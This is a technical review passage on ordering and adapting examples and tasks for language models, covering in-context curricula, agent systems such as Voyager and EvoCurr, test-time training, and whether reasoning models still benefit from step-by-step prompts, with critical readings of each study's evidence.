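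The LBS3 experiments covered five models, from Qwen1.5 14B to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight sets of mathematics, commonsense and logic questions. The comparison methods included hand-written demonstrations and two earlier methods, Self-ICL and Auto-ICL, in which the model writes practice problems without grading them by difficulty. All the methods that used demonstrations had the same number. LBS3 had the best average for every model, ahead of the next best by 2.0 points for Llama 3 70B and by 6.9 for GPT-4 Turbo. With three practice problems, LBS3 takes six model calls, while hand-written demonstrations need one.

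Luo and colleagues then varied how many of the three practice problems were easy and how many were analogous. Two easy problems and one analogous problem gave the best result in 13 of 18 tests. Three easy problems always gave the worst, averaging 2.75 points below three analogous ones. Easy examples were therefore the least useful for solving the target problem itself. Luo and colleagues argue that their main use is to help the model solve the analogous problems correctly.

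Human checks of the practice solutions support this. For one set of logic questions, Llama 3 70B solved 78.7% of its analogous problems with no easy ones before them, 80% with one and 84% with two. For GSM8K, the figures were 92.6%, 94% and 96%. These differences are small given that the last figure in each series is based on only 50 problems, but accuracy rose with the number of easy problems on all three question sets examined.

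The order therefore serves a different purpose in LBS3 than in ICCL. In LBS3, the easy problems have to come first because their solutions go into the prompts for the harder ones, much as least-to-most prompting passes a subproblem's answer to the next call. This is a reason for the model to *solve* the practice problems from easy to hard. Changing the mix of easy and hard problems does not test whether it matters in what order the model rereads them before attempting the target problem.

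### Dozens of worked solutions

A prompt with only a few demonstrations leaves little to order. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 worked solutions in one prompt. They argue that at this scale it matters that the model can understand the demonstrations and that each one leads smoothly to the next.

Choosing demonstrations similar to the question helped when the task was to sort bank customers' queries into 77 categories. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, however, the most similar demonstrations did worse than either the most dissimilar ones or an unselected set. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a geometry problem about the altitude of a right triangle. A search for similar problems returned another one about right triangles, but its solution relied on 60-degree angles and didn't help with the first. In contrast,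 Vu and colleagues found that the five most similar examples beat random ones on MATH. The two studies used different models and numbers of examples, and either difference could explain the conflict.

To test the first principle, Chung and colleagues replaced the textbook solutions with solutions the model wrote. With 16 geometry demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.6% using the textbook solutions and 35.6% using its own, even though the researchers had kept only the ones that reached a wrong answer. Qwen2.5 14B rose from 58.4% to 61.1% with the same change.

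They conclude that models learn best from reasoning they can follow. But they varied who wrote the solutions, and a model's own solutions also match its style and layout, which may explain some of the benefit. A set built from a model's mistakes probably leans towards harder problems, so "understandable" does not mean "easy" here. The advantage of a model's own solutions over a stronger model's also depended on how many were used. On number theory, Qwen3-8B did better with 16 or 32 solutions written by Qwen3-14B than with its own. With 128, it scored 88.5% using its own solutions and 81.2% using the stronger model's.

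The order also mattered less when the demonstrations were Llama's own solutions instead of textbook ones. Over five random orders of the textbook solutions, the standard deviation of Llama's geometry score was between 3.6 and 8.1 points, depending on the number of demonstrations. With its own solutions, it was between 0.7 and 1.6 points, which left much less to gain from choosing a good order.

With more demonstrations, order mattered less for classification, as in earlier studies, but Chung and colleagues report that it mattered more for reasoning. The results were less clear when they repeated the experiment with new demonstrations. Qwen3-8B's standard deviation on number theory rose from 0.8 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.4 with 128, but Qwen3-14B's did not rise.

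Their own ordering method makes the second principle precise. An embedding model turns each demonstration i into a list of numbers eᵢ, which acts as a point in space, with similar texts lying close together. An order of demonstrations then traces a path through these points. If vᵢ = eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁ is the step from one demonstration to the next, the path turns at point i by the angle

θᵢ = arccos( (vᵢ · vᵢ₊₁) / (|vᵢ| |vᵢ₊₁|) ).

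The total of these angles is the path's curvature, which is low when the path has few abrupt changes of direction. Among random orders of the same mathematics demonstrations, those with lower curvature tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.55). Finding the order with the lowest curvature is infeasible with 128 points, so the method looks for a short, fairly straight route, as in the travelling salesman problem. This search takes less than a minute on an ordinary processor.

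Chung and colleagues compared the smooth order with the original order on three tasks, using GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B with 16 to 128 demonstrations. The smooth order improved accuracy in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the average gain over all 24 was 1.6 points. The largest gain was 5.4 points, for GPT-5.2 on geometry with 64 demonstrations. As a control, they put the same demonstrations in an order that turned as sharply as possible while keeping neighbours close together. The smooth order did better than this one in all 16 comparisons, by 2.7 points on average. Although the control order was designed to be bad and was therefore easy to beat, the result suggests that smoothness matters beyond grouping similar problems.

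None of this supports ordering examples from easy to hard. A path has the same curvature in both directions, so a smooth order that starts with the easiest problem scores the same as its reverse. The formula doesn't make the path start with the basics, although Chung and colleagues compare their method to a textbook that builds from basic to advanced ideas.

Another of their controls puts an upper bound on how much a model can be learning from the solutions, whatever their order. They kept every geometry question and final answer but replaced all the reasoning with a copy of the reasoning from the first demonstration. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 9.4 points with the correct reasoning and by 8.1 points with the irrelevant copy. Qwen3-14B's gain shrank more, from 6.9 points to 3.6.

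### Subtasks first

There is more reason to order examples from easy to hard when the easy ones teach parts of the hard task. Ma and colleagues' ladder comes close to this, and order also seemed to matter more in training when the easy problems were components of the hard ones. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) studied the idea by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from scratch.

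The full task was to compute the remainder when b raised to the power aˣ is divided by 59. With a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the exponent is 2³ = 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4. The model gets pairs of inputs and outputs, but not a or b, and has to work out the rule from them.

One group of models trained on curriculum sequences, which showed examples of aˣ, then examples of bˣ, and then the combined task. A second group trained on the same kinds of examples, but each sequence contained only one task. Lee and colleagues tested both groups on pairs of a and b that had never appeared together in training.

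The curriculum models usually answered the first combined question correctly before seeing any solved examples of the combined task. The other models had no information about a and b at that point, so they could only guess. They improved as combined examples accumulated but levelled off at a higher error rate than the curriculum models.

The two groups also seemed to compute the answer differently. Lee and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given quantity from a network's internal activity. While the curriculum models worked on the combined task, the probes could recover both b and the intermediate value aˣ, and did so best from layers 5 and 6 of 8, before the answer appeared in the last layer. The probes recovered the intermediate quantities much less well from the other models, though those models often reached the right answer.

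A probe can find information that a network does not use, so Lee and colleagues added a behavioural test. They showed the subtasks for one pair of numbers and then asked for the combined task with a different pair. Models that had trained on ten examples of each subtask and four of the combined task failed completely, even after seeing further combined examples, so they were evidently relying on the subtasks. Models that had trained on four examples of each subtask and sixteen of the combined task recovered slightly. Probes suggested that these models used the subtasks mainly for the first combined question and then learned directly from the combined examples. Subtasks should therefore help most when the prompt contains few or no solved examples of the full task.

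These models were trained on about 200 million sequences with the same layout, so they had ample opportunity to learn what the layout meant. A frozen language model has not had this training, but Lee and colleagues point out that textbooks and essays often introduce the parts of an idea before combining them, which might teach it something similar. They suggest testing large models on new tasks presented this way.

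## Can a frozen model be led through tasks that adapt to its results?

An in-context curriculum is complete before the model starts work, so it can't respond to how the model is doing. Adaptive task sequencing can, because the scaffold waits for the result of one task before it sets the next. A typical system repeats five steps:

1. Propose a task that should be within reach.
2. Have the frozen model attempt it, by writing an answer, a plan or a program.
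3. Score the attempt, using a game, a set of correct answers or another model as the judge.
4. Store what worked, in a form that later prompts can include.
5. Make the next task harder after a success and easier after a failure.

A frozen model keeps nothing from one task to the next, so what worked has to be stored outside it, in code, notes, examples or the environment the model acts on.

Scoring matters nearly as much, since the score determines both what is stored and which task comes next. If the judge passes a faulty program, later tasks will build on the fault.

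This loop also differs from ADaPT, which splits a task after a failure. ADaPT's subtasks are parts of the original problem, whereas the easier tasks in this loop are separate problems.

### Voyager and its library of programs

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early system, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and combine them into tools. It uses GPT-4 without access to the model's weights. GPT-4 proposes each task from a prompt that lists the player's possessions and surroundings and the tasks completed and failed. The prompt also includes the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible and an instruction that the next task should not be too hard.

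GPT-4 then writes a program to carry out the task. The scaffold runs it and returns any error messages, along with messages from the game, such as a notice that an iron chestplate needs seven more ingots. A separate GPT-4 call checks whether the task is done. After four unsuccessful drafts, the scaffold requests a different task.

Programs that pass go into a skill library. The scaffold indexes each one by a short description and adds the five most relevant programs to the prompt for each new task. New programs can call old ones. For instance, the program for smelting iron calls another that builds a furnace.

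Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the rival agents. To test Voyager's curriculum, Wang and colleagues listed 101 items that Voyager had obtained and drew each new task from that list at random. Voyager then discovered 93% fewer items, which would be about four instead of 63.

This effect is huge, but order matters in Minecraft in a way it doesn't in most problems. A player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds, and keeps these tools from one task to the next. A randomly drawn task might be to get a diamond sword when the player owns nothing. The experiment therefore shows that tasks must be feasible, but not that working up gradually teaches the system anything. A better test of gradual progression would draw at random from the tasks that are feasible at the time.

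Wang and colleagues also tried a hand-written list of ten tasks, which did worse than the automatic curriculum. But the list leads to a single diamond, while the score counts distinct items, so the list was unlikely to score higher.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the library of saved programs. They put the agent in a new world with no possessions and gave it four new goals, three times each. GPT-4 split each goal into steps, so the curriculum played no part. With the library, the agent succeeded all 12 times and needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the goal. Without it, the agent still succeeded 11 times but needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds, so the library reduced the rounds per goal by between a fifth and a half.

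When Wang and colleagues removed the judge and let GPT-4 revise each program three times instead, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. The judge sometimes missed signs of success, such as a piece of string in the inventory, which meant the player had killed a spider. The task-setter occasionally set tasks that required a copper sword, which does not exist in the game.

### EvoCurr: five attempts at one battle

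Voyager's curriculum has no final goal. Cheng and colleagues, who described the lack of adaptive guidance at inference as a gap, built EvoCurr to reach a specific one. The target is a battle in StarCraft II, a strategy game, with 46 units of seven types against 33 enemy units of five types. A model has to write a Python script that controls its whole side. Four roles share the work, all filled by language models:

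- The *designer* sets the next battle. It sees the target, the current battle, the results and the history. If the win rate is above a threshold, its prompt tells it to increase the difficulty, and otherwise to adjust it.
- The *planner* writes a strategy, drawing on facts about the units and on a record of earlier strategies with their win rates.
- The *coder* turns the strategy into a script, starting from the script for the previous battle.
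- The *critic* reads the error messages or battle results and suggests changes, and the planner and coder try again.

Because the model is frozen, its progress is stored in the script. An early script, for five marines against two enemies, has the marines fire at the weakest enemy and step back when it comes too close. A later one first moves the marines, the marauders (heavier infantry) and the medical aircraft away from area attacks, then gives orders to each type of unit in turn. If the coder can't win a battle after several attempts, the designer sets an easier one, and the coder starts again from the last script that worked.

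A script passes if it wins at least 67% of its games. Cheng and colleagues ran the whole system five times, always starting with the five marines. The table gives the win rate for each battle in order.

| Run | Practice battles | Target battle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67%, 67%, failed, 67%, 67% | 100% |
| 2 | 100%, 67%, failed, failed | not reached |
| 3 | 100%, failed, 100%, failed, 100%, failed, failed | not reached |
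| 4 | 67%, 100%, failed | not reached |
| 5 | 67%, 67%, failed, 67%, 67% | failed |

One of the five runs succeeded, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 0.5% to about 72%. At the lower end, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 2.5%, and at the upper end, the chance of at most one success is 2.5%. The result is therefore consistent with a method that almost never works or one that usually does.

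Runs 1 and 5 had the same five practice battles, with the same units on both sides and the same results, but only run 1 won the target battle. Cheng and colleagues credit its success to the way the curriculum built up complexity, which can't explain why the two runs ended differently. The difference must come from the scripts the coder happened to write or from luck during the battles.

Run 3 is also discouraging. Its fourth battle was too hard for the coder, so the designer set an easier one, which the coder's script won every time. The designer then set the fourth battle again, unchanged, and the coder failed again, so winning the easier battle had not prepared it for the harder one.

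The pass mark may be too easy to reach by luck. Every win rate in the table is 67% or 100%, which suggests that each test is three games and a script needs two wins to pass. If so, a script that wins only 40% of its games passes 35% of the time, and a coder that writes three such scripts has a 73% chance that at least one passes. The designer would then raise the difficulty because of a script that usually loses.

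Cheng and colleagues say that EvoCurr did significantly better than generating a script for the target battle directly, but the largest omission is the direct method's score, which appears in neither the main text nor the appendix. They also don't name the language model. Even if the direct method had failed in all five of five runs, the evidence would be weak, because if the two methods were equally good, a single success among ten runs would come from EvoCurr 50% of the time. With five runs each, EvoCurr would have needed four successes against none to make chance an unlikely explanation.

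A fair comparison would also give the direct method as many drafts as EvoCurr used across all its battles, with the critic's comments after each draft. EvoCurr is a clear design for adaptive sequencing, but the experiment doesn't show that the sequence helps.

### Storing successes without choosing the tasks

A system can reuse what worked without adjusting the difficulty of its tasks. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their agent started with a few examples written by people, then worked through a set of practice tasks and saved a full record of each success, including its reasoning and actions. It discarded failed attempts because it is hard to tell which step caused the failure. When the agent faced a new decision, the scaffold retrieved the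 most similar records and put them in the prompt as demonstrations.

The tests covered household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and a game of combining elements (Wordcraft). The test tasks were separate from the practice tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
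| With the agent's own successes added | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| With a selection of its best successes | 93 | 82 | 69 |
| Human-written examples only, best of three attempts | 92 | 80 | 64 |
| Model fine-tuned on the selected successes | 96 | 79 | 74 |

On ALFWorld, the agent's own stored successes helped about as much as switching to a better model, the larger GPT-4o, which scored 88% with only the human-written examples. They also helped about as much as allowing two or three attempts at each test task. The agent with stored successes needs only one attempt, which is an advantage when a user can't tell which of three attempts succeeded or can't undo a wrong action.

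Sarukkai and colleagues don't describe ordering the practice tasks from easy to hard, and the next task doesn't depend on the last result. The store may still produce a mild curriculum without anyone measuring difficulty or designing a sequence. Only solved tasks enter the store, so its early contents come from tasks the agent could already do, and those help it solve others.

Most of the benefit also came early. The agent's ALFWorld score rose from 73% to 84% after the first 100 practice tasks, and the other 3,400 added five points. A good curriculum might reach 84% sooner, but the experiment leaves little room for it to raise the final score.

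The choice of what to keep made a clearer difference. Five agents that practised on the same tasks ended up with stores of noticeably different quality, partly because an early success shapes many later ones. Sarukkai and colleagues used two remedies. They ran five stores in parallel and, each time the number of tasks doubled, replaced the worst store with a copy of the best. They also scored each saved attempt τ by what happened when the agent used it as a demonstration:

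Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

The sums run over the tasks for which the scaffold retrieved the attempt. The outcome oᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and fᵢ is the number of times the scaffold retrieved the attempt during that task. An attempt retrieved three times in a successful task and once in a failed one scores 0.75. The final store keeps only the best-scoring attempt at each practice task. This removes attempts that succeeded despite a bad decision that the model might copy in a later task.

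These results and Voyager's suggest that the order of tasks is likely to matter when later tasks depend on earlier ones. Each ALFWorld task starts afresh, so failing one doesn't make the next one harder, and storing successes is enough to produce large gains. In Minecraft, one task supplies the tools for another. EvoCurr falls in between, since each battle starts afresh but each script builds on the previous one. None of the three studies compares easy-to-hard with random order when every task is possible from the start, so the value of adapting the difficulty for a frozen model remains unmeasured.

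### Training the model that rewrites the prompt

A system can also store instructions instead of demonstrations and revise them after each batch of results. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. One copy, the solver, stays frozen. The other acts as an editor that reads the solver's instructions, the solver's answers to a few problems and the correct answers, then writes better instructions for the next batch.

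Most such systems rely on a model's existing skill at editing. Chen and colleagues trained the editor with reinforcement learning, rewarding each edit by the change in the solver's accuracy on a separate set of problems. Rewarding final accuracy alone would favor an edit that lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% over one that raises it from 30% to 60%.

When the system is in use, it keeps every version of the instructions in a tree and can return to an earlier one if a line of edits goes badly. It chooses which version n to edit next by the highest value of

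R̄ₙ + C√(ln N / vₙ),

where R̄ₙ is the version's accuracy on the separate problems, N is the number of rounds so far and vₙ is the number of times the system has already edited that version. The second term favours versions it has seldom tried, and C sets how strongly.

The solver wrote queries for five databases that the editor had not trained on, and averaged 57.2% with the original instructions. An untrained editor raised this to 62.2%, and the trained one to 67.3%, so the loop and the training contributed about five points each. With GPT-5, a far larger model, as the editor without special training, the solver reached 65.2%. The trained editor could also guide other solvers without further training.

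This method guides a frozen solver adaptively by changing its instructions, but the problems come in random batches, so their difficulty doesn't adapt. It also needs correct answers for problems from the same database, both to write the edits and to compare the versions. A company with a log of checked queries has these answers, but someone with a single unsolved problem does not.

### Changing the weights just before answering

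Test-time training changes the model itself, so it doesn't need a store. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) use the target questions, without their answers, to select about 1,000 practice problems from a collection of 265,000. A program or a small checking model can verify the answers to these problems. They call the selection a test-time curriculum and train the model on it with GRPO, as in an ordinary training run.

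The method uses the model's own embeddings to select practice problems that reduce its uncertainty about the target question. This uncertainty starts at 1, and a practice problem with a similarity of 0.8 to the target lowers it to 0.42. Adding an exact copy of that problem lowers it only to 0.39, but adding a different problem that is equally similar to the target, and has a similarity of 0.64 to the first problem, lowers it to 0.26. The method therefore favors practice problems that are both relevant and varied.

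The baseline was the same training on 1,000 problems picked at random from the collection. The table shows averages across seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science.

| Model (% correct) | Before training | Random problems | Targeted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.3 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5 | 29.8 | 31.8 |

Training on any problems at all accounted for 65% to 81% of each gain, and targeting the problems added two to four points. The scores in both trained columns are somewhat inflated, because Hübotter and colleagues report the stretch of each training run that scored best on the test questions.

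Some of the improvement may also come from learning the required answer format. They allow for this by assuming that a badly formatted answer is no more likely to rest on correct reasoning than an average one. Suppose a model starts with 20% of its answers marked correct and 80% in a readable format. Under that assumption, its reasoning was right at most 25% of the time (20/80). If training raises its score to 40%, at least 15 of the 20 points gained reflect better reasoning. They still found a substantial gain for Qwen3-8B by this stricter measure.

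The main version selects problems by relevance and ignores difficulty, so it isn't a curriculum in the easy-to-hard sense. A variant adapts to results by tracking the model's estimated success rate on each problem and selecting only from those between 20% and 60%. This helped Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on mathematics. Hübotter and colleagues think the variant is useful mainly when the available problems are badly matched to the model's ability, which agrees with the evidence from ordinary training.

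*DiSCTT* (Moradi and Mudur, 2026) trains a model on the test questions themselves. The method has no access to correct answers, so it has the model answer each question eight times and treats the most common answer as correct. If at least 45% of the answers agree, the question counts as easy, and the model learns to imitate a solution that reached the common answer. Otherwise the question counts as hard, and the model trains on it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the common answer by an unusual but relevant route. The system sorts the questions again after each cycle, so a question can move from hard to easy as the model improves.

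On MATH-500, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 51.4% to 75.2%. An earlier method that used reinforcement learning on every question reached 60.6% and took longer. If the most common answer is wrong, the model becomes more confident in a mistake. This risk is greatest on the hardest questions. On AIME 2024, 97% of the questions fell below the threshold, so at most three of the eight attempts supported the answer treated as correct. The same model still improved there, from 10.0% to 23.7%, or about four more questions out of 30.

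The main comparison omits self-consistency, in which the frozen model answers each question many times and returns the most common answer. This takes much less compute than the training and uses the same information. Without its score, it's hard to tell how much of the gain required changing the weights.

### What the update buys, and what it costs

Hübotter and colleagues offer better evidence that an update does more than voting can. In mathematics and science, a single answer after targeted training was right more often than the majority vote over 64 answers from the model trained on random problems. With eight attempts per problem on AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B got at least one right answer 62% of the time after targeted training, up from 40%, so it was solving problems that it had rarely solved before, even in several tries.

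Practice takes a lot of computation when there are only a few questions to solve. Two passes over 1,000 practice problems, with 16 answers per problem in each pass, produce 32,000 answers. For the 30 questions of AIME 2025, that is more than 1,000 practice answers per question, and the weight updates take additional computation. Moradi and Mudur needed 52 hours on a machine with eight graphics processors for the 500 questions of MATH-500, or about six minutes per question. Their other reported runs took from 16 to 124 hours.

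The updated model is also specialized. Hübotter and colleagues found that models trained for one benchmark did badly on unrelated ones. Moradi and Mudur report that their method produced gains on several benchmarks outside the training set, though the two studies measured different things. A user who switches between kinds of work may need separate weights for each, whereas with a frozen model they only need to change the prompt.

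Sarukkai and colleagues compared the two approaches most directly, because they used the same experience for both. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the selected successes that the frozen agent had used as demonstrations. The fine-tuned model scored three points higher than the frozen agent on ALFWorld and five points higher on Wordcraft, but three points lower on InterCode-SQL. Once an agent has a good record of successes, it may not matter much whether they go into the weights or the prompt.

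Weight updates and prompt revision can also be combined. *COEVO* (2026) describes a system that does both in the same training run. In one case study, the system accepted only 11 of 20 proposed revisions, and the prompt did not simply grow more detailed during training.

Stored text can move between systems. When Wang and colleagues gave Voyager's skill library to AutoGPT, a rival agent, AutoGPT succeeded in four of 12 trials in the new world, having failed all 12 without the library. Fine-tuned weights work only in their own model, so a developer who adopts a newer model has to repeat the training. But stored text takes up room in every prompt. Sarukkai and colleagues' agent rereads six to ten past attempts, or extracts from them, at each decision, while the fine-tuned version needs none.

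## Do models trained to reason still gain from guidance?

After Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on its own past successes, the agent no longer had to reread them. Developers have done much the same with step-by-step reasoning on a far larger scale. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning taught models to write out steps, backtrack and correct themselves. Prompting for these behaviors should therefore help less now. How much less depends on the task, because training covers some kinds of work better than others.

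### Training a model on its own guided work

Early reasoning models were weak at multi-turn tool use, in which a model calls software while talking with a user, for example to look up a booking and then change it. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on such tasks from the BFCLv3 benchmark. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.1% and 38.9%, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 50.0%.

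Xu and colleagues looked for the cause by sorting the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, into splitting the task, revising earlier steps, checking results and deducing. On multi-turn tool tasks, the model seldom split the task and instead wrote long stretches of unproductive revision, which they call lazy reasoning. Prompts modelled on least-to-most and decomposed prompting, both designed in 2022, made it plan first and follow the plan, and its accuracy rose considerably. So this reasoning model still gained from guidance, because it seldom split these tasks unprompted.

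They then trained the model on work it had produced under guidance:

1. The model splits each training task into subtasks. Its prompt includes the correct sequence of tool calls and a few examples.
2. It solves the subtasks, one after another if they depend on each other.
3. A program joins the subtasks, reasoning and tool calls into one continuous solution, and discards any that fail a check against the correct sequence.
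4. The model trains on 40,000 of these solutions. Its prompt now contains only the original task, so it has to learn to produce the split itself.
5. The model goes through reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks.

The fourth step raised the multi-turn score from 33.0% to 57.5%, and the full procedure raised it to 63.8%. Reinforcement learning without the first four steps lowered the score to 26.8%. Errors caused by lazy reasoning fell from 45% to 6%.

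In the fifth step, GRPO had little to compare because the model, after training on the joined solutions, gave very similar answers to any one task. Xu and colleagues therefore rewarded tokens about which the model was uncertain whenever the ordinary advantage vanished. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised the average over their two main benchmarks from 55.6% to 57.6% but lowered the multi-turn score from 67.4% to 63.8%. The decompositions had a much larger effect than this added reward.

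Good splits depended on help in the first step. When the model had neither the correct tool calls nor examples, 74% of its splits succeeded, and after training on splits made this way it scored 20.3% on τ-bench, the other benchmark, down from 29.0% before any of this training. With both kinds of help, 93% of the splits succeeded and the score was 37.1%. The model learned to split tasks without help by training on splits that it needed help to make reliably.

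Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, needed only the correct final answers. They started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model that does not reason at length by default. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy, the decomposer, to write sub-questions, and rewarded it if a solver given those sub-questions got at least one of several attempts right. The decomposer came to write brief, general hints, usually two per problem. For a problem about students in two clubs, the sub-questions were how to apply set theory and how to set up equations.

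The other copy, the solver, trained on the original problems with GRPO. When it did badly on a problem, it tried again with the sub-questions. The system then trained it to produce the correct solutions from those attempts without the sub-questions, because it would not have them in the test. The solver averaged 26.5% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.4% after ordinary GRPO and 20.9% before training. Doubling the number of attempts per problem in ordinary GRPO gave 23.2%, so the extra attempts don't explain the difference. For three other models, the advantage over GRPO was only about one point.

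Most of the method's gain over ordinary GRPO depended on removing the sub-questions during training. On four of the benchmarks, the full method averaged 35.4%, a version that kept them in during training averaged 31.0%, and ordinary GRPO averaged 30.4%. Chen and colleagues also trained a solver that received sub-questions with every problem, in both training and testing. It did better for the first 100 steps and then stopped improving, which they attribute to reliance on the hints.

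### When examples get in the way

Guidance can lower a model's score if the model no longer needs it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on GSM8K's word problems, with and without solved examples. One of them, Mathstral, was trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and, for each kind of example, shows the best result from prompts with 1 to 16 randomly chosen examples.

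| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Examples from the dataset, written by people | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| Examples it wrote after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Human-written examples raised Llama's score by 13 points but lowered Mathstral's by almost 10 and Qwen's by 1. (The text of the paper gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with these examples, but its table has 87.6%.)

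Pushkin and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show a model how to write out its steps, but they also pull it towards another writer's style and answer format, and towards details of unrelated problems. Llama often failed to reason properly without help, so the guidance outweighed the distraction. Mathstral writes out its steps anyway, so it gained nothing from the guidance to offset the distraction.

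Mathstral's other results fit this account. Its score rose from 74.2% to 83.6% when its own solutions replaced the human-written ones, so most of the harm came from how the examples were written rather than from having examples. Chung and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model's own solutions in much longer prompts. But Mathstral did no better with its own examples than with none, so they seem to have added nothing it hadn't already learned.

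The answer format also caused problems. With one human-written example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the marker that the dataset puts before each answer, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked for the final number. Qwen was usually right but hadn't copied the marker. With four examples, adding an instruction about the answer format lowered its score from 87.6% to 82.8%, even though the second prompt collected the answers in both cases. Following the format apparently made Qwen's reasoning worse. The same instruction raised Mathstral's score slightly, from 72.1% to 73.7%, so this form of distraction does not affect every model.

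All three models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion weights. None is a reasoning model like o1, and grade-school word problems are easy for current models. The study is good evidence that examples can distract a model, but it provides little evidence of how large the effect is in 2026. It also used random examples, and careful selection might have reduced the harm.

The short instruction "Let's think step by step" did better than the human-written examples for every model. It added 14 points for Llama and 2.3 points each for the two stronger models, Mathstral and Qwen. Those 2.3 points cut Mathstral's errors by a seventh and Qwen's by a fifth, though Pushkin and colleagues call the gains marginal.

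### Asking for steps, or paying for them

For full reasoning models, even an explicit request for a chain of thought may add very little. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (Salah and Muneer, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Meincke and colleagues that such requests gave these models minimal benefit.

Salah and Muneer tested Grok-4.1, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off, on 39 Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The prompt either gave the problem alone or began with "Solve this step by step." They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The model answered each problem once in each combination of settings. The table gives the number of correct answers.

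| Temperature | Reasoning on, problem alone (of 39) | Reasoning on, "step by step" (of 39) | Reasoning off, both prompts (of 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 23 | 21 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 20 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 23 | 3 |

The simplest reading of Salah and Muneer's results is that asking for steps made no difference, which agrees with Meincke and colleagues. Over all four temperatures, the plain prompt produced 87 correct answers and the request for steps produced 85. Salah and Muneer conclude instead that the better prompt depends on the temperature, since the plain prompt did better at 0.4 and 0.7 and the request for steps did better at 1.0. If they are right, tests at a single temperature could miss a benefit from prompting. But the gaps are only two or three problems, and a score on 39 problems has a standard error of about three.

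Grok-4.1 answered 172 of 312 questions correctly (about 55%) with its trained reasoning mode on, and 23 of 312 with it off. Half the prompts with reasoning off still asked for steps. Even if all 23 correct answers came from that half, asking for steps would have produced a score of only 15%.

Developers now let users set how much a model reasons. OpenAI offers up to seven levels of effort, from "none" to "max", though each model supports only some of them. It recommends low effort for tasks such as drafting and data analysis, medium for most work, and the second-highest level, "xhigh", only when a user's own tests show a clear benefit. Google has four levels for its Gemini models, from "minimal" to "high", but Gemini 4 does not support "minimal". Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes a similar effort setting for Claude. Within a given level, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also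 reason longer about harder questions.

These settings now control some of what prompt wording used to control. In Anthropic's tests, telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from reasoning at medium effort or above, so the company advises users to lower the effort instead. Some recent models do not let users change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave it out of their requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 does not accept sampling parameters, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*. Users of these models therefore cannot exploit Salah and Muneer's pattern, even if it is real.

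Effort costs money, because OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though users can't see them, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. More effort can also make results worse. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, a model at high effort may overthink or search needlessly if its instructions conflict, it has no clear stopping point, or it has unrestricted access to tools. An effort setting also carries no information about the problem, so it can make a model work longer on a bad plan but can't supply a better one.

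### What developers advise

The companies' advice has moved away from telling models how to think. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for the generation of o3 and o4-mini, already called "think step by step" unnecessary for reasoning models and sometimes harmful. The later guide to GPT-5.5 extends this to detailed procedures. According to OpenAI, developers used to write these because older models strayed more easily, but such instructions can narrow the range of solutions that GPT-5.5 considers.

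OpenAI recommends describing the desired result rather than the steps to reach it, except where the exact path matters. Its example customer-service prompt defines success as basing the decision on the available policy and account data, completing any permitted action, and asking for the smallest missing piece of information if the model lacks evidence. The prompt doesn't specify the order in which to inspect the records.

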